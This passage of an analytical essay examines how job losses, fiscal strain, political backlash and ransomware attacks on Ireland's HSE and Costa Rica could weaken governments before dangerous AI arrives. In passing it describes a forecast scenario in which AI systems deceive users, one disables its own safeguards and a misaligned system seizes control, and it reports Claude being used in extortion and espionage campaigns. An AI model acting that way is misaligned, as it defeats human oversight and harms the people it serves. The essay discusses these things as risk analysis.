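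Emergencies often pushed planning aside. The Cabinet Office had rearranged its priorities for at least 32 emergencies since 2009. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the inquiry that such changes were normal, though he described Yellowhammer as an extreme case. A small standing team had to handle each emergency, and planning for later ones was the easiest work to postpone.

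The effect of the lost work on the response to Covid-19 is harder to judge. The board was preparing for influenza, and its work plan left out restrictions on movement and other radical ways of controlling transmission, although a ministerial committee had asked for work on them. No British exercise had tested mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. A departmental "workload prioritisation exercise" had put a separate study of how East Asian countries used quarantine on hold, and it was still on hold in 2020. That study might have been more useful against a coronavirus than many of the unfinished flu plans. The inquiry's shorter *Report and Recommendations In Brief* also lists flawed risk assessment, a strategy unchanged since 2011 and groupthink among advisers as problems. Outcomes also depended on factors outside planning, including public trust.

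Dowden argued that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, built up larger stocks of critical medicines and gained a better understanding of supply chains. Dowden and Michael Gove, who agreed with him, had both held office while the pandemic work was stalled, so they had a reason to stress the benefits. But some of the benefits were real, and a full estimate of the damage would have to subtract them. Extra staff and medicines could help once the pandemic began, but they could not replace a finished plan to protect care homes.

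The board may also have made the gap harder to see. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him because it seemed to show that the work was being done. A minister who knew that nobody was doing the work might have asked for it.

### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

Yellowhammer took people away for a limited time. In the United States, the attacks of September 2001 had a more lasting effect because they led Congress to reorganize the agencies themselves. One of the main reasons for creating the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979 had been to keep disaster preparation close to the response. With the Homeland Security Act of 2002, Congress moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security and gave much of the work of preparing for terrorism to a separate office with a background in law enforcement.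 In 2003, the department's secretary overruled FEMA's director, Michael Brown, and also gave that office control of most grants to states and cities.

Weeks before Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Homeland Security* (2005) that the Department of Homeland Security had awarded states and local governments $11.3 billion in four years, primarily to prepare for terrorism. Of the 15 emergency scenarios on which the department based its planning, 12 were terrorist attacks. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House select committee's report on the response to Katrina, gives two examples of the effect. Alabama officials said that funding rules forced them to build almost all of their roughly 50 annual exercises around terrorism. New Orleans asked for money to buy cheap aluminium boats for rescuing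 people from floods, and the department refused.

But preparing for terrorism is often useful in a flood. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities that the department wanted from emergency services applied to natural or accidental disasters as well as to attacks. Most of the others concerned prevention, such as intelligence work, which can't stop a hurricane. The grants could also pay for some equipment that served both purposes, such as communications equipment, which received $925 million in the 2004 fiscal year. A former head of the grants office said that some local officials had read the rules too narrowly. Spending on one danger therefore doesn't have to reduce preparation for another, at least where both require the same radios and search teams.

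FEMA's loss of experienced staff is harder to dismiss. When Katrina struck, the agency had about 500 vacancies in roughly 2,500 positions, and eight of its ten regional directors were acting. The heads of its preparedness, response and recovery divisions had all left since 2003. FEMA once had a national response team of about 125 hand-picked people who trained together and had their own satellite equipment. Funding for such teams ran out after 2002, training stopped, and by 2004 they were little more than lists of names. The agency's senior field officers warned Brown of this in a June 2004 memo, but the House committee found no sign that anyone had acted on it.

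During the storm, William Carwile, who led the federal response in Mississippi, never had enough qualified people and had to fill FEMA posts with forestry staff and city firefighters. The deputy to his counterpart in Louisiana estimated that the advance team there had about half the people it needed for a single day shift.

Four months before Katrina, Dave Liebersbach, then president of the association of state emergency managers, told Congress that the successful response to the hurricanes of 2004 had depended on programmes from earlier years. He warned in the same testimony, in April 2005, that if nothing changed the country would fail in a similar season five years later. An agency can perform well for some time after it has stopped training and replacing people, so a good response to one AI incident would not show that a government was still maintaining its ability to handle the next.

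Officials disagreed over how much of the failure to blame on the focus on terrorism. Brown said that joining the department had permanently cut FEMA's operating budget by 14.8%. Department officials denied any cut, saying that the money had moved with functions transferred elsewhere or had come from unspent funds. CBS News reported that the department's secretary, Michael Chertoff, rejected the charge that it saw itself as a counterterrorism agency. Brown also gave some of the strongest evidence of earlier warnings. In the Senate's investigation, *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), he said he had told senior White House officials several times that FEMA lacked money and staff. But he had resigned under pressure after the storm and had an obvious interest in spreading the blame.

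Katrina might have overwhelmed a well-staffed FEMA too. It required three statewide operations at once, and the House Select Committee found evidence that FEMA's response was in some respects larger than any before it. The storm knocked out communications, and rumours of violence made many federal workers turn back from New Orleans. Officials also used their resources poorly. The committee noted that the Department of Homeland Security read its plan for catastrophic incidents as covering only disasters with little or no warning, so it did not apply the plan to a hurricane that forecasters had predicted. FEMA's loss of experienced staff also had other causes, including an ageing workforce and low job satisfaction.

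The staffing shortage still made the response worse, according to the people who ran it, though nobody can say by how much. The case also shows a weakness in the recovery model, in which any reform helps against whatever comes next. Congress made a large reform after 2001, and emergency managers believed it had left the country less prepared for hurricanes. A government that rebuilt its AI agencies around fraud or job losses might likewise become better at handling those problems and worse at noticing a system escaping its developers' control.

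### Public worry and official time

Public concern may also have limits. Psychologists use the phrase "finite pool of worry" for the idea that greater worry about one danger leaves less for others. People disagree about whether talk of human extinction from AI distracts from the harm AI already does. If worry is finite, the reverse could also happen, and layoffs or fraud could make people care less about a danger that has not yet appeared.

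Surveys and experiments can test whether people have a fixed limit on worry, so that more concern about one danger means less about another. A survey can ask the same people about climate change before and during a pandemic. An experiment can show some participants headlines about extinction and others different headlines, then compare how concerned the two groups are about present harms. If greater concern about one danger did not reduce concern about the other, that would be evidence against a fixed limit, at least for those dangers and those people.

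A survey that found people very concerned about several dangers at once would not show that ministries had enough staff to work on all of them. A respondent can tick "very concerned" next to ten dangers, but an official who spends the day on one has no time that day for the others. In February 2017, the British prime minister, Theresa May, told colleagues that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk facing the country. Officials later stopped work on it because they had something more urgent to do, and they could have done so without changing their minds about the risk.

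Lasting public concern about dangerous AI would still make it harder for politicians to drop the subject during a recession. In Jones and Baumgartner's account, angry or frightened constituents are one of the main reasons a neglected issue returns to the agenda. But public pressure mostly affects what politicians decide, and carrying out their decisions takes trained people, whom a government cannot produce in a week.

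### When every emergency involves AI

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research describes a future in which nearly all the competing emergencies come from AI, whereas Brexit had little to do with pandemics, or terrorism with hurricanes. In his post *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), the world goes from AI that transforms the economy to superintelligence in six months to three years. During that time, several dangers become serious at almost the same time. States may go to war over AI, someone may use it to create a pandemic, a company or country may use it to seize power, or a misaligned system may take control itself.

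The people in the story make defensible decisions under time pressure, and none of them has to be foolish or malicious. At least three companies are within six months of one another, so each has reason to fear that stopping would only give a rival the lead. Governments want the economic growth and fear falling behind other countries. The armed forces help protect the companies but have not taken them over, so it is unclear who is responsible. AI systems regularly deceive their users and sometimes cause deaths, but their benefits still exceed their harms, so no single failure seems to justify drastic action. People blame one another for the race and fail to coordinate before one of the dangers ends in catastrophe.

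In this scenario, the response fails even though leaders are paying attention to AI. They still have to decide which AI problem to deal with first. A president who has one afternoon to choose between a stolen model, a rival's military preparations and a system that has disabled its own safeguards faces the same difficulty as one comparing terrorism with influenza. People may also be concerned about the wrong part of the problem. Hobbhahn assumes that any political will that exists is mostly about lost jobs.

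The story is a forecast built on assumptions, and Hobbhahn presents it as his median picture of how a catastrophe would happen, not of how AI development will go. It also only partly supports the claim about weakened institutions. Governments in the story fail mainly because they never built enough capacity, and they might have failed in the same way even if weaker AI had not harmed them. The scenario illustrates why the quality of institutions could matter in the last years before superintelligence, but it offers no evidence that earlier disruption would have reduced that quality.

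Because time is short in his scenario, Hobbhahn recommends that more people switch to "triage mode" and doubts the value of work without a clear route to results within a year. That may be sensible for a researcher who shares his timelines. A government office that adopted the same rule would postpone much the same kind of work that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat postponed in 2019, and if superintelligence came later than expected, the office would have gone without that preparation needlessly.

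One of his assumptions is that governments create AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced AI, but never give them much money or a strong mandate. Budgets and organization charts are poor evidence of whether real institutes and regulators are in that position. Better evidence would be the number of vacancies and acting heads, when a team last practised together, and how many of its own recommendations it has carried out. Officials could dispute whether FEMA's budget had fallen, but its empty posts were plain to see, and Britain's readiness board still existed during the year in which it did not meet. Cuts can also remove specialists altogether, as happened at the American cyber agency.

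The other work these same people would have to do in an emergency would matter just as much. Someone who can judge whether a new model is dangerous may also be the person a minister wants when an AI system breaks into a hospital network or fabricated videos spread before an election. Weaker AI could therefore divert the specialists needed to respond to dangerous AI, and do so more directly than Brexit diverted pandemic planners. Those incidents would also give the specialists practice and might persuade the government to hire more of them, in which case the diversion would do less harm than it did in Britain.

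## Job losses, public finances and political backlash

A government that wants more AI specialists has to pay for them, and a legislature has to approve the money. Weaker AI could make both harder by putting people out of work. Displaced workers pay less tax and claim more in benefits, and they may vote for different politicians.

### Employment so far

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. However, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. This gap has widened steadily since the economists first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable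 gap.

The figure compares two groups, so it does not mean that AI has put a fifth of these young people out of work. Some of those missing from the exposed occupations may have found jobs elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that critics challenged the original finding immediately. Firms can have other reasons to hire fewer beginners. For example, remote work makes new employees harder to train. However, the Stanford research institute SIEPR points to separate studies that found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, so any decline that started earlier needs another explanation. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, describes research on AI and the labour market as still at an early stage.

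If employers are mainly hiring fewer beginners rather than laying off workers, the public cost is less visible. An American graduate who never gets a first job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, so the government loses tax revenue without paying much more in benefits.

### A worked budget

Larger job losses would reduce payroll tax revenue just as more people needed unemployment benefits and retraining (*Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). How much this costs a government depends on how heavily it taxes wages compared with profits. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) puts the European Union's average tax rate in 2023 at 37.0% on labour income and 19.6% on capital income.

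Suppose an economy has a national income of €1,000 billion, with €520 billion from wages and €480 billion from capital, roughly the European proportions. At those rates, the two taxes raise about €286 billion. Now suppose AI takes over the work of people who earned 5% of all wages, or €26 billion. None of them finds another job, output stays the same, and their former pay becomes profit.

Tax revenue falls by €4.5 billion because the government now takes 19.6 cents of each of those euros instead of 37. If the displaced workers receive benefits worth 40% of their old pay, spending rises by €10.4 billion. The budget is then €14.9 billion worse off, or about 1.5% of national income, more than two-thirds of it from the benefits.

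In the table, public services such as schools and hospitals cost €183 billion at the start, and any growth is split between wages and profits in the same proportions as after the displacement. Other assumptions give quite different results.

| What happens to the displaced workers and the economy | Change in the budget balance (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| No new jobs, and the government taxes the extra profit | −14.9 |
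| No new jobs, and the extra profit goes abroad untaxed | −20.0 |
| All find new jobs at 80% of their old pay | +3.2 |
| No new jobs, but the economy grows by 10% and services cost the same | +13.3 |
| No new jobs, the economy grows by 10% and spending on services grows with it | −5.0 |

New jobs would more than close the gap, because the workers who took them would stop claiming benefits and pay tax on their wages. Without new jobs, the economy would have to grow by about 5% to close the gap if spending on services stayed flat, or by about 15% if spending rose in step with the economy. The government could instead close the gap by raising its tax rate on capital income by just under 3 percentage points, provided that the owners of capital did not respond by moving it or investing less. The example leaves out consumption taxes, so it understates the revenue a real government would gain from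 growth.

The job losses economists have measured so far would have very little effect on such a budget. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations hold 2% of all jobs and earn 60% of average pay. If 19% of those jobs disappeared, and all the workers who lost them stayed out of work and received the benefits, the gap would be about €0.7 billion, or less than 0.1% of national income.

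### Can growth pay for it?

Bastani and colleagues study the same question with a model of the whole economy, in which AI increases the share of tasks that capital can do in place of labour. In their main scenario, a further 5% of tasks move from labour to capital in private firms, and half as many in public services. Output grows by about 12%, but if the government expands public services as much as people want, the deficit rises by 0.87 percentage points of value added, the model's measure of national income.

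Almost all of the rise comes from the difference between the two tax rates. Each percentage point of national income that moves from labour to capital costs the government about 0.17 points of revenue. Services such as nursing also become relatively more expensive, because wages rise across the economy while nursing remains labour-intensive, but this adds less than 0.1 points.

If the government instead keeps the quantity of services fixed, the deficit falls by 1.54 points. Between those extremes, services could grow by 7.3% without worsening the budget, compared with the 11.3% people would want. Growth can therefore cancel the loss as long as public services become a smaller part of the economy. Bastani and colleagues do not try to predict whether voters would accept that while their own incomes were rising.

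A working government can manage an increase of 0.87 points, which is about two-thirds of the rise in age-related spending that the European Commission expects between 2022 and 2070. The change might also come slowly. Labour's share of income has fallen by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year in recent decades, and at that rate the private-sector part of the scenario would take 25 to 50 years. But AI could make it happen much faster. A government that had to close the gap within one parliamentary term would have fewer options than one that could phase in new taxes over decades.

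The model probably understates the cost of a fast transition, because it assumes that everyone who wants a job has one. It also assumes that benefit payments grow only in line with the economy, whereas benefits made up most of the gap in the worked example. Bastani and colleagues say that their results understate the pressure if payments grow faster than the economy, for instance to help workers through the disruption.

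Tax revenue can fall even where employment does not. Acemoglu and co-authors (2025) found that Dutch firms that adopted robots had about 15% more output and 4% more employees than similar firms that did not, but labour's share of their income was about 5 percentage points lower. The adopters may have taken business from competitors, so the comparison does not show how overall employment changed. But it suggests that a finance ministry watching only the unemployment rate could miss a shrinking tax base.

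### Changing what governments tax

A large enough fall in labour's share would defeat any attempt to rely on taxing wages. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a labour tax can raise as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when the tax rises. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of output when labour earns 60% of income, but only about 18% when labour earns 20%. As labour's share approaches zero, so does the maximum. These are shares of output, and the economy may grow a great deal at the same time. If it became about two and a half times as large, the smaller share would be worth as much as the larger one had been.

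Korinek and Lockwood consider AI that can do virtually all economically valuable work, including physical work. Such AI might well already be dangerous. For earlier disruption, the formula is useful mainly for indicating the direction of the effect, because labour's share would still be well above zero.

They recommend moving to taxes on consumption, which also reach people who live on income from capital. In the United States, a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace every existing tax. They also favour heavy taxes on rents, which are returns above the minimum needed to attract investment, such as a monopolist's extra profit. They would avoid taxing the normal return on capital for as long as possible, because such taxes discourage investment. That rules out taxes on robots or computing power in the early stages, but not a charge on AI services sold to consumers.

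Other economists are more willing to tax AI directly. In the model from *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), such a tax becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists proposals for taxing capital income, wealth, robots, AI chips and the use of generative AI. A finance minister who wanted to act early would therefore have to choose among many proposals with little agreement among experts to guide the choice.

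For many countries, where AI profits are located may matter more than which tax they choose. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which taxes can reach the gains depends on how much of AI's intellectual property foreigners own. Bastani and colleagues similarly find that when foreign investors supply the extra capital, the deficit rises even if public services do not grow. Taxing capital could therefore work well in a country where AI companies are based but badly in one that pays to use their products.

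History gives some reason to think that tax systems adapt. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School counts the welfare state of the late 19th century and the modern income tax of the early 20th among past responses to major economic change. He notes that such responses sometimes came late. A tax reform might therefore restore a government's finances only after dangerous AI had arrived.

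A large deficit need not weaken the part of government that deals with dangerous AI. An office of 500 specialists who cost €200,000 each would need €100 million a year, less than 1% of the gap in the worked example. A government could protect that office while cutting almost everything else. The response is more likely to suffer if ministers freeze hiring in every department, or if it requires expensive measures, such as public computing centres or income support for people whose employers have to switch off an unsafe system.

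### From lost jobs to votes

Financial problems of this kind also have political effects, and the evidence for those effects is stronger. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) examined how American politics changed after imports from China surged in the 2000s. For each commuting zone, a group of counties that share a labour market, they calculated how much Chinese imports had grown in the industries that employed people there.

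Strong demand in America can raise imports and employment together, so a simple comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase in imports that came from changes in China. They compared places at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure to imports, adjusting for their earlier voting, industries and population.

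Between 2002 and 2010, turnout among registered voters rose by 2.6 percentage points more in the exposed places than in less exposed ones. Donations from the most liberal third of donors grew by about 35% more, and those from the most conservative third by about 23% more, while donations from moderates did not clearly differ. The chance of electing a Republican to Congress rose by 11.8 points more. By 2016, the chance of electing a conservative Republican had risen by 13.2 points more. Moderate Democrats lost the most. The Republican share of the vote did not clearly change, and the party seems to have gained votes mainly in close districts.

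These effects are large, but the estimates are rough. The result for Republicans is only just statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the result for conservative Republicans is not. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". Exposed counties with a white majority turned towards conservative Republicans, while exposed majority-minority counties turned towards liberal Democrats.

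Imports rose most steeply just after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but the exposed districts did not become more likely to elect Republicans until 2010. The effect then lasted at least until 2016, although the surge in Chinese exports had largely run its course. The damage arrived late and outlasted the shock, which is worse than in the recovery model, where repair begins at once. Autor and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a study of financial crises, which found only a temporary increase in polarized voting in legislatures.

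If dangerous AI is close, the same delay makes political backlash less likely to impair the response. If job losses in 2027 changed the membership of Congress only in 2036, that change would come too late to affect a response needed in 2031. Job losses from AI could affect elections faster than job losses from imports did, particularly if the people losing work are as well connected as Leicht expects.

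Robots are a closer parallel to AI than imports are. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A voter's current job is a poor measure of exposure to automation, because robots may already have pushed that person out of a more exposed job. The researchers therefore estimated what work each voter would probably have done before automation, then combined this with how easily machines could do that work and how fast the country was adopting robots. More exposed voters were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for attitudes to immigration, cultural traditionalism and globalization.

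An earlier working paper by Anelli and the same co-authors found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. If AI has the same effect, governments may find it harder to persuade people to accept emergency measures. Colantone is more hopeful about public finances. He told Bocconi University that import competition had ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots are successful and produce resources that could pay for redistribution.

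In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to find out which English and Welsh parishes had threshing machines before the Swing riots of 1830. Parishes with machines were more likely to have riots. To check that the machines were a cause, they used the local soil's suitability for wheat, since threshing machines were mainly useful in wheat-growing areas. The authorities crushed the riots and transported hundreds of people to Australia. Two years later, Parliament passed the Reform Act, which gave more men the vote. Evidently, both repression and reform can follow unrest over machines, and we can't predict which to expect from the number of riots.

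These studies record how people voted, gave money, answered surveys or rioted, and none measures the capacity to govern a new technology. A direct test would examine whether legislatures in the affected places took longer to pass laws on unfamiliar problems, or whether their agencies lost expert staff. A Congress with fewer moderates will probably find compromise harder, but it can still act quickly on an issue where both wings want the same thing.

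Autor and colleagues describe research by James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, who found that members of Congress from districts exposed to import competition became more likely to support protectionist bills, whichever party held the seat. Their votes on other matters did not change systematically. These politicians had noticed what was hurting their constituents and tried to do something about it, so they seem to have been responsive rather than paralysed.

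### What angry voters might ask for

AI may be harder to blame for job losses than Chinese imports were. A factory closure is visible and affects a whole town. Autor and colleagues think this concentration made the consequences of trade easy to recognize and therefore politically important. A graduate whose job applications go unanswered cannot tell which of them AI affected, and the thousands of others in the same position are spread across the country. They could instead blame immigrants, universities or whichever party is in office.

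People might also react to job losses that they only expect. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites a warning by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment above 10% within a few years. Researchers can test the effect of such warnings by showing a forecast to a random half of a group, then asking everyone about their trust in democracy and their support for regulating AI. A study would need to measure both, because the warning could easily lower trust while raising support for regulation. Any effect measured a few minutes after people read a forecast may also fade by the next election.

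People who lose out economically may not support the policies that would repair the public finances. In a model by Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini that Autor and colleagues discuss, globalization can lead voters to identify less with their class and more with their nation or culture. Those who have lost out then demand more protection from trade but less redistribution. If AI had this effect, displaced workers might vote against the taxes that would fund their benefits, and the budget gap would last longer. This is one possible outcome in a theoretical model, and other economic shocks could lead voters to identify more with their class.

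Where voters do blame AI for job losses, whether the resulting policy helps with dangerous systems depends on its details. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the tax proposals of 2026 mostly centre on a levy on the use of AI. Such a levy could raise money and slow the replacement of office workers, but neither it nor a ban on AI in call centres would cover a company that trained a dangerous system and kept it for its own research.

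A tax on computing power would apply to training AI models as well as using them. To collect it, officials would need to know who owns large numbers of AI chips and where the chips are. A regulator would need the same information to stop a dangerous training run. Korinek and Lockwood consider this tax a mistake in the early stages because it would discourage investment. A government worried about catastrophe might accept lower investment, and voters angry about job losses could give the tax enough support to pass, even if few of them were thinking about catastrophe.

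## Cyberattacks on governments and essential services

A cyberattack can stop a ministry's work overnight, whereas job losses would weaken a government over years. Many of the worst attacks use ransomware, which encrypts an organization's files so that staff cannot open them. The criminals then demand money to unlock the files and often threaten to publish stolen copies.

An attack like this reduces capacity in several ways. Services that depend on the locked systems stop. Staff leave their usual work to rebuild those systems or do by hand what the computers did. Money goes to consultants and new equipment. Officials have to make decisions without some of their data, or with data they cannot trust. The public may also lose confidence in a government that failed to protect it.

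Records of the cyberattacks on Ireland's health service in 2021 and Costa Rica's government in 2022 give dates and costs for much of this damage. Neither was an AI attack, but they show how such damage affects a state, which is relevant here if weaker AI makes similar attacks more frequent or more severe.

### Ireland's health service in 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) provides Ireland's public health care and has more than 130,000 staff. Early on 14 May 2021, criminals set off ransomware that encrypted about 80% of its computer systems, by its managers' estimate. The HSE switched off the rest to contain the damage. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services that morning. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres. Staff carried handwritten forms to laboratories, and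 one surgeon telephoned a family doctor to ask the whereabouts of a patient who had already had the operation. Emergency care and the ambulance service continued.

The attackers released a decryption key within a week, although the HSE had refused to pay. About half of the HSE's applications were working again a month after the attack, and 99% were working after 130 days. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by the state's Comptroller and Auditor General, compares the 130 days with an average of 70 days to contain a data breach at 550 organizations. PwC thought recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without the key. It also judged the attack relatively simple and thought that one aimed at medical devices or at destroying data could have done far more harm, so the HSE's recovery time is not a worst case.

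The extra work fell on people who had already been through four waves of Covid-19. Managers identified a risk of burnout among those running the recovery, called in occupational health staff to check on them and introduced rotas. The army and other state bodies sent help. After the systems came back, hospitals still had to enter the records staff had kept on paper, and some data could not be retrieved.

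The HSE never calculated the cost of this staff time. Its recorded spending on the attack in 2021 was about €51 million, which was 0.2% of its total budget but equal to a quarter of its IT budget. A government could easily afford that, but replacing several months of specialists' time is harder, for the same reason that Britain's pandemic planners could not make up the year they lost to Brexit.

### A country's view of an epidemic

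The attack also made it harder to notice health threats, the first step in responding to them. Ireland's Health Protection Surveillance Centre tracks infectious diseases through a national reporting system. The HSE shut this system down as a precaution, although the attackers had not compromised it. Many of the laboratories and public health departments that supplied its data had no working computers for several weeks. Normal surveillance of Covid-19 stopped in the middle of the pandemic, as the centre explained in *Reporting on epidemiology of COVID-19 from the national Computerised Infectious Disease Reporting* (2021).

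Daily figures for Covid deaths were still missing six weeks after the cyberattack, according to Echo Live's *HSE says 52 Covid deaths have occurred since cyberattack*. The HPSC resumed its weekly report on deaths on 12 August and its outbreak report a week later (HPSC, 2021). Case reporting from the national system resumed on 2 September, after staff worked through a backlog of about 75,000 cases.

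During those months, the centre still published provisional case counts from another HSE database, without the usual checks. When the validated figures replaced them, the country's total fell by about 1,700, or roughly 2% of the cases diagnosed since the attack. An error of that size would rarely change a minister's decision. The online vaccination system was down for only a few hours, and testing centres found another way to make appointments.

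The missing reports on outbreaks and deaths were a more serious loss, because such reports help officials see where a disease is spreading and whom it is killing. Ireland was also tracking a disease it had already been counting for more than a year. If someone used dangerous AI to create a new pathogen, the first sign might be a few odd laboratory results in different towns, and an improvised database would be much less likely to connect them.

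### Costa Rica in 2022

Two waves of ransomware attacks targeted 27 public institutions in Costa Rica in 2022, according to *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, an account by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE. The first wave began on 17 April, and its victims included the Ministry of Finance. The second began on 31 May and hit the Caja, the social security fund that runs the public hospitals and clinics.

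The attack on the Finance Ministry threatened the government's income. It affected customs revenue and taxes on income and capital gains, which had supplied 52% of government revenue in 2021, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's (2022). For a time, the state could not collect or verify taxes digitally. It also could not track its general revenue and spending, as the agency noted in *Government of Costa Rica FAQ on the sovereign credit implications*, so ministers were making budget decisions without knowing how much of the budget they had used.

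A substitute payment system opened on 13 June, and the customs system returned on 24 June after a two-month outage, according to VATupdate. The government moved tax deadlines from the spring to the end of June or July. Moody's still expected a deficit close to its earlier forecast of 4.8% of GDP, which suggests that the government eventually collected most of the delayed revenue.

Several ministries had to rebuild their digital infrastructure, with technical help from the United States, Spain and Israel. Ireland also relied on outside specialists. Outside help works when one country is attacked, but if AI let criminals attack a dozen governments in the same month, the countries that usually send experts might need them at home.

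Health care took longer to recover. The Caja had spent years building a single digital health record, and the Inter-American Development Bank's case study of the project, *Expediente digital único en salud (EDUS) de Costa Rica*, reports that staff were using it in 99% of consultations. This was a success, as the study says, but it also meant that almost every consultation depended on a system that an attack could take offline. PwC found a similar pattern in Ireland, where the services that still used paper records were arguably the best prepared to keep going. A government that uses AI to become more capable may likewise lose more of its capacity if the AI stops working.

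After almost three months, 130 of the Caja's 147 health centres had the record back (QCOSTARICA, *CCSS enables EDUS in health centers after almost three months*). Some patients' clinical data were permanently lost, although the government spent $25 million trying to recover the Caja's and the Finance Ministry's data (QCOSTARICA, *Costa Rica did not pay hackers, rather millions to restore data*). In late June, the national ombudsman was still pressing the Caja to settle sick pay owed from before the attack (Defensoría de los Habitantes, *Pago de incapacidades y licencias en la mira de la Defensoría*, 2022).

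A new administration took office during all this, in May 2022. The IMF's *Costa Rica* (2022) lists the attack's aftermath among the problems the new government faced, along with high commodity prices, slower growth among trading partners and tighter credit. The government was still able to respond, and by 13 May the president had declared a national emergency over the attacks (INCIBE's *Costa Rica declares state of national cyberemergency* (2022)). The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rican Emergencies Commission With Green Light* reports that the decree put the country's disaster commission in charge of drawing up a plan and finding the money for it.

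Making improvements across the state was harder. A year later, the comptroller's office (Contraloría General de la República) audited the Health Ministry, which is separate from the Caja. A draft of its *Informe de auditoría de carácter especial sobre la seguridad de la información* (2023) reports that the ministry was not managing cybersecurity risks at all. The ministry had apparently not taken one of the most basic steps to protect its systems, even after other institutions had lost theirs.

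### How long the damage lasted

Services in both countries recovered far sooner than the defences that should have protected them.

| What had to recover or be built | Time after the attack |
|---|---|
| Half of the Irish health service's applications | 1 month |
| Costa Rica's customs system | 2 months |
| Digital records at 88% of the Caja's health centres | Almost 3 months |
| Validated Covid-19 case reporting in Ireland | More than 3 months |
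| 99% of the Irish health service's applications | Just over 4 months |
| A permanent head of cybersecurity at the HSE | About 4 years |
| The HSE's planned security improvements | 7 years of work, by its own estimate |

If a service suffered an attack like Ireland's once every five years, it would be recovering about 7% of the time. One attack a year would raise that to 36%. A single attack is therefore unlikely to leave institutions still weak when dangerous AI arrives, unless the two come within months of each other. The HSE restored half of its applications in one month, whereas the institutions in the recovery model needed 17 months to close half of any gap.

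The slow items in the table are harder to interpret. The HSE estimated that it would need almost €657 million over seven years to make the improvements PwC had recommended. By June 2022, it had completed 3 of the 83 main recommendations. In 2025, the HSE reported that it had invested about €102 million in cybersecurity since the attack (HSE, 2025). It had hired a permanent head of information security only in the months before that report, although PwC had called for one in 2021. The two sums may not cover the same work, but they suggest that most of the programme had still not been paid for after four years.

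Much of this work would have been needed without the attack. Before May 2021, the HSE had about 15 people in cybersecurity roles and more than 30,000 workstations running an outdated version of Windows, and its internal audits had warned about old software. The attack exposed those weaknesses and gave people a reason to pay to fix them. The HSE introduced round-the-clock monitoring of its network and expected its IT operating budget to rise from €82 million to €140 million the next year. These changes probably left the health service better protected against another attack, though they came more slowly than PwC wanted.

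### Public confidence after an attack

The political scientists Ryan Shandler and Miguel Alberto Gomez argue in *The Hidden Threat of Cyber-attacks* (2022) that cyberattacks undermine public confidence in government, a danger that is easy to miss if one counts only broken equipment and stolen money.

IGCC's *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* summarizes dozens of experiments by one research group, with about 10,000 respondents in the United States, England, Israel and Germany. The researchers exposed people to cyber operations in controlled settings and measured their political attitudes. They conclude that even an attack with no visible damage can reduce trust in government, distress the public and encourage violent and isolationist views.

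Because experiments assign participants at random, they are good evidence that an attack causes the change in attitudes. They are weaker evidence of how long the change lasts, and lower trust would impair a response to dangerous AI only if it persisted or if repeated attacks kept trust low.

In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gomez and Shandler advise leaders to release more information after a cyberattack, because people feel less dread once they understand how limited the attack was. They admit that officials may dislike this advice while an investigation is still uncertain.

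Ireland did not follow it very well. Three months after the attack, The Irish Times' *Covid-19* complained about how little information the health service was giving out. In August 2022, 15 months after the attack, the HSE still had not told the people whose personal data the criminals had stolen. Some of this silence resulted from the damage itself, since a health service without working records has trouble finding out whose data are missing. Governments may therefore have the most trouble explaining an attack when a clear explanation is most needed.

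### What AI adds

Criminals have since begun to use AI for similar attacks. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. The victims included government bodies, emergency services and health-care providers. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to do most of the work of attacking about 30 targets, including companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

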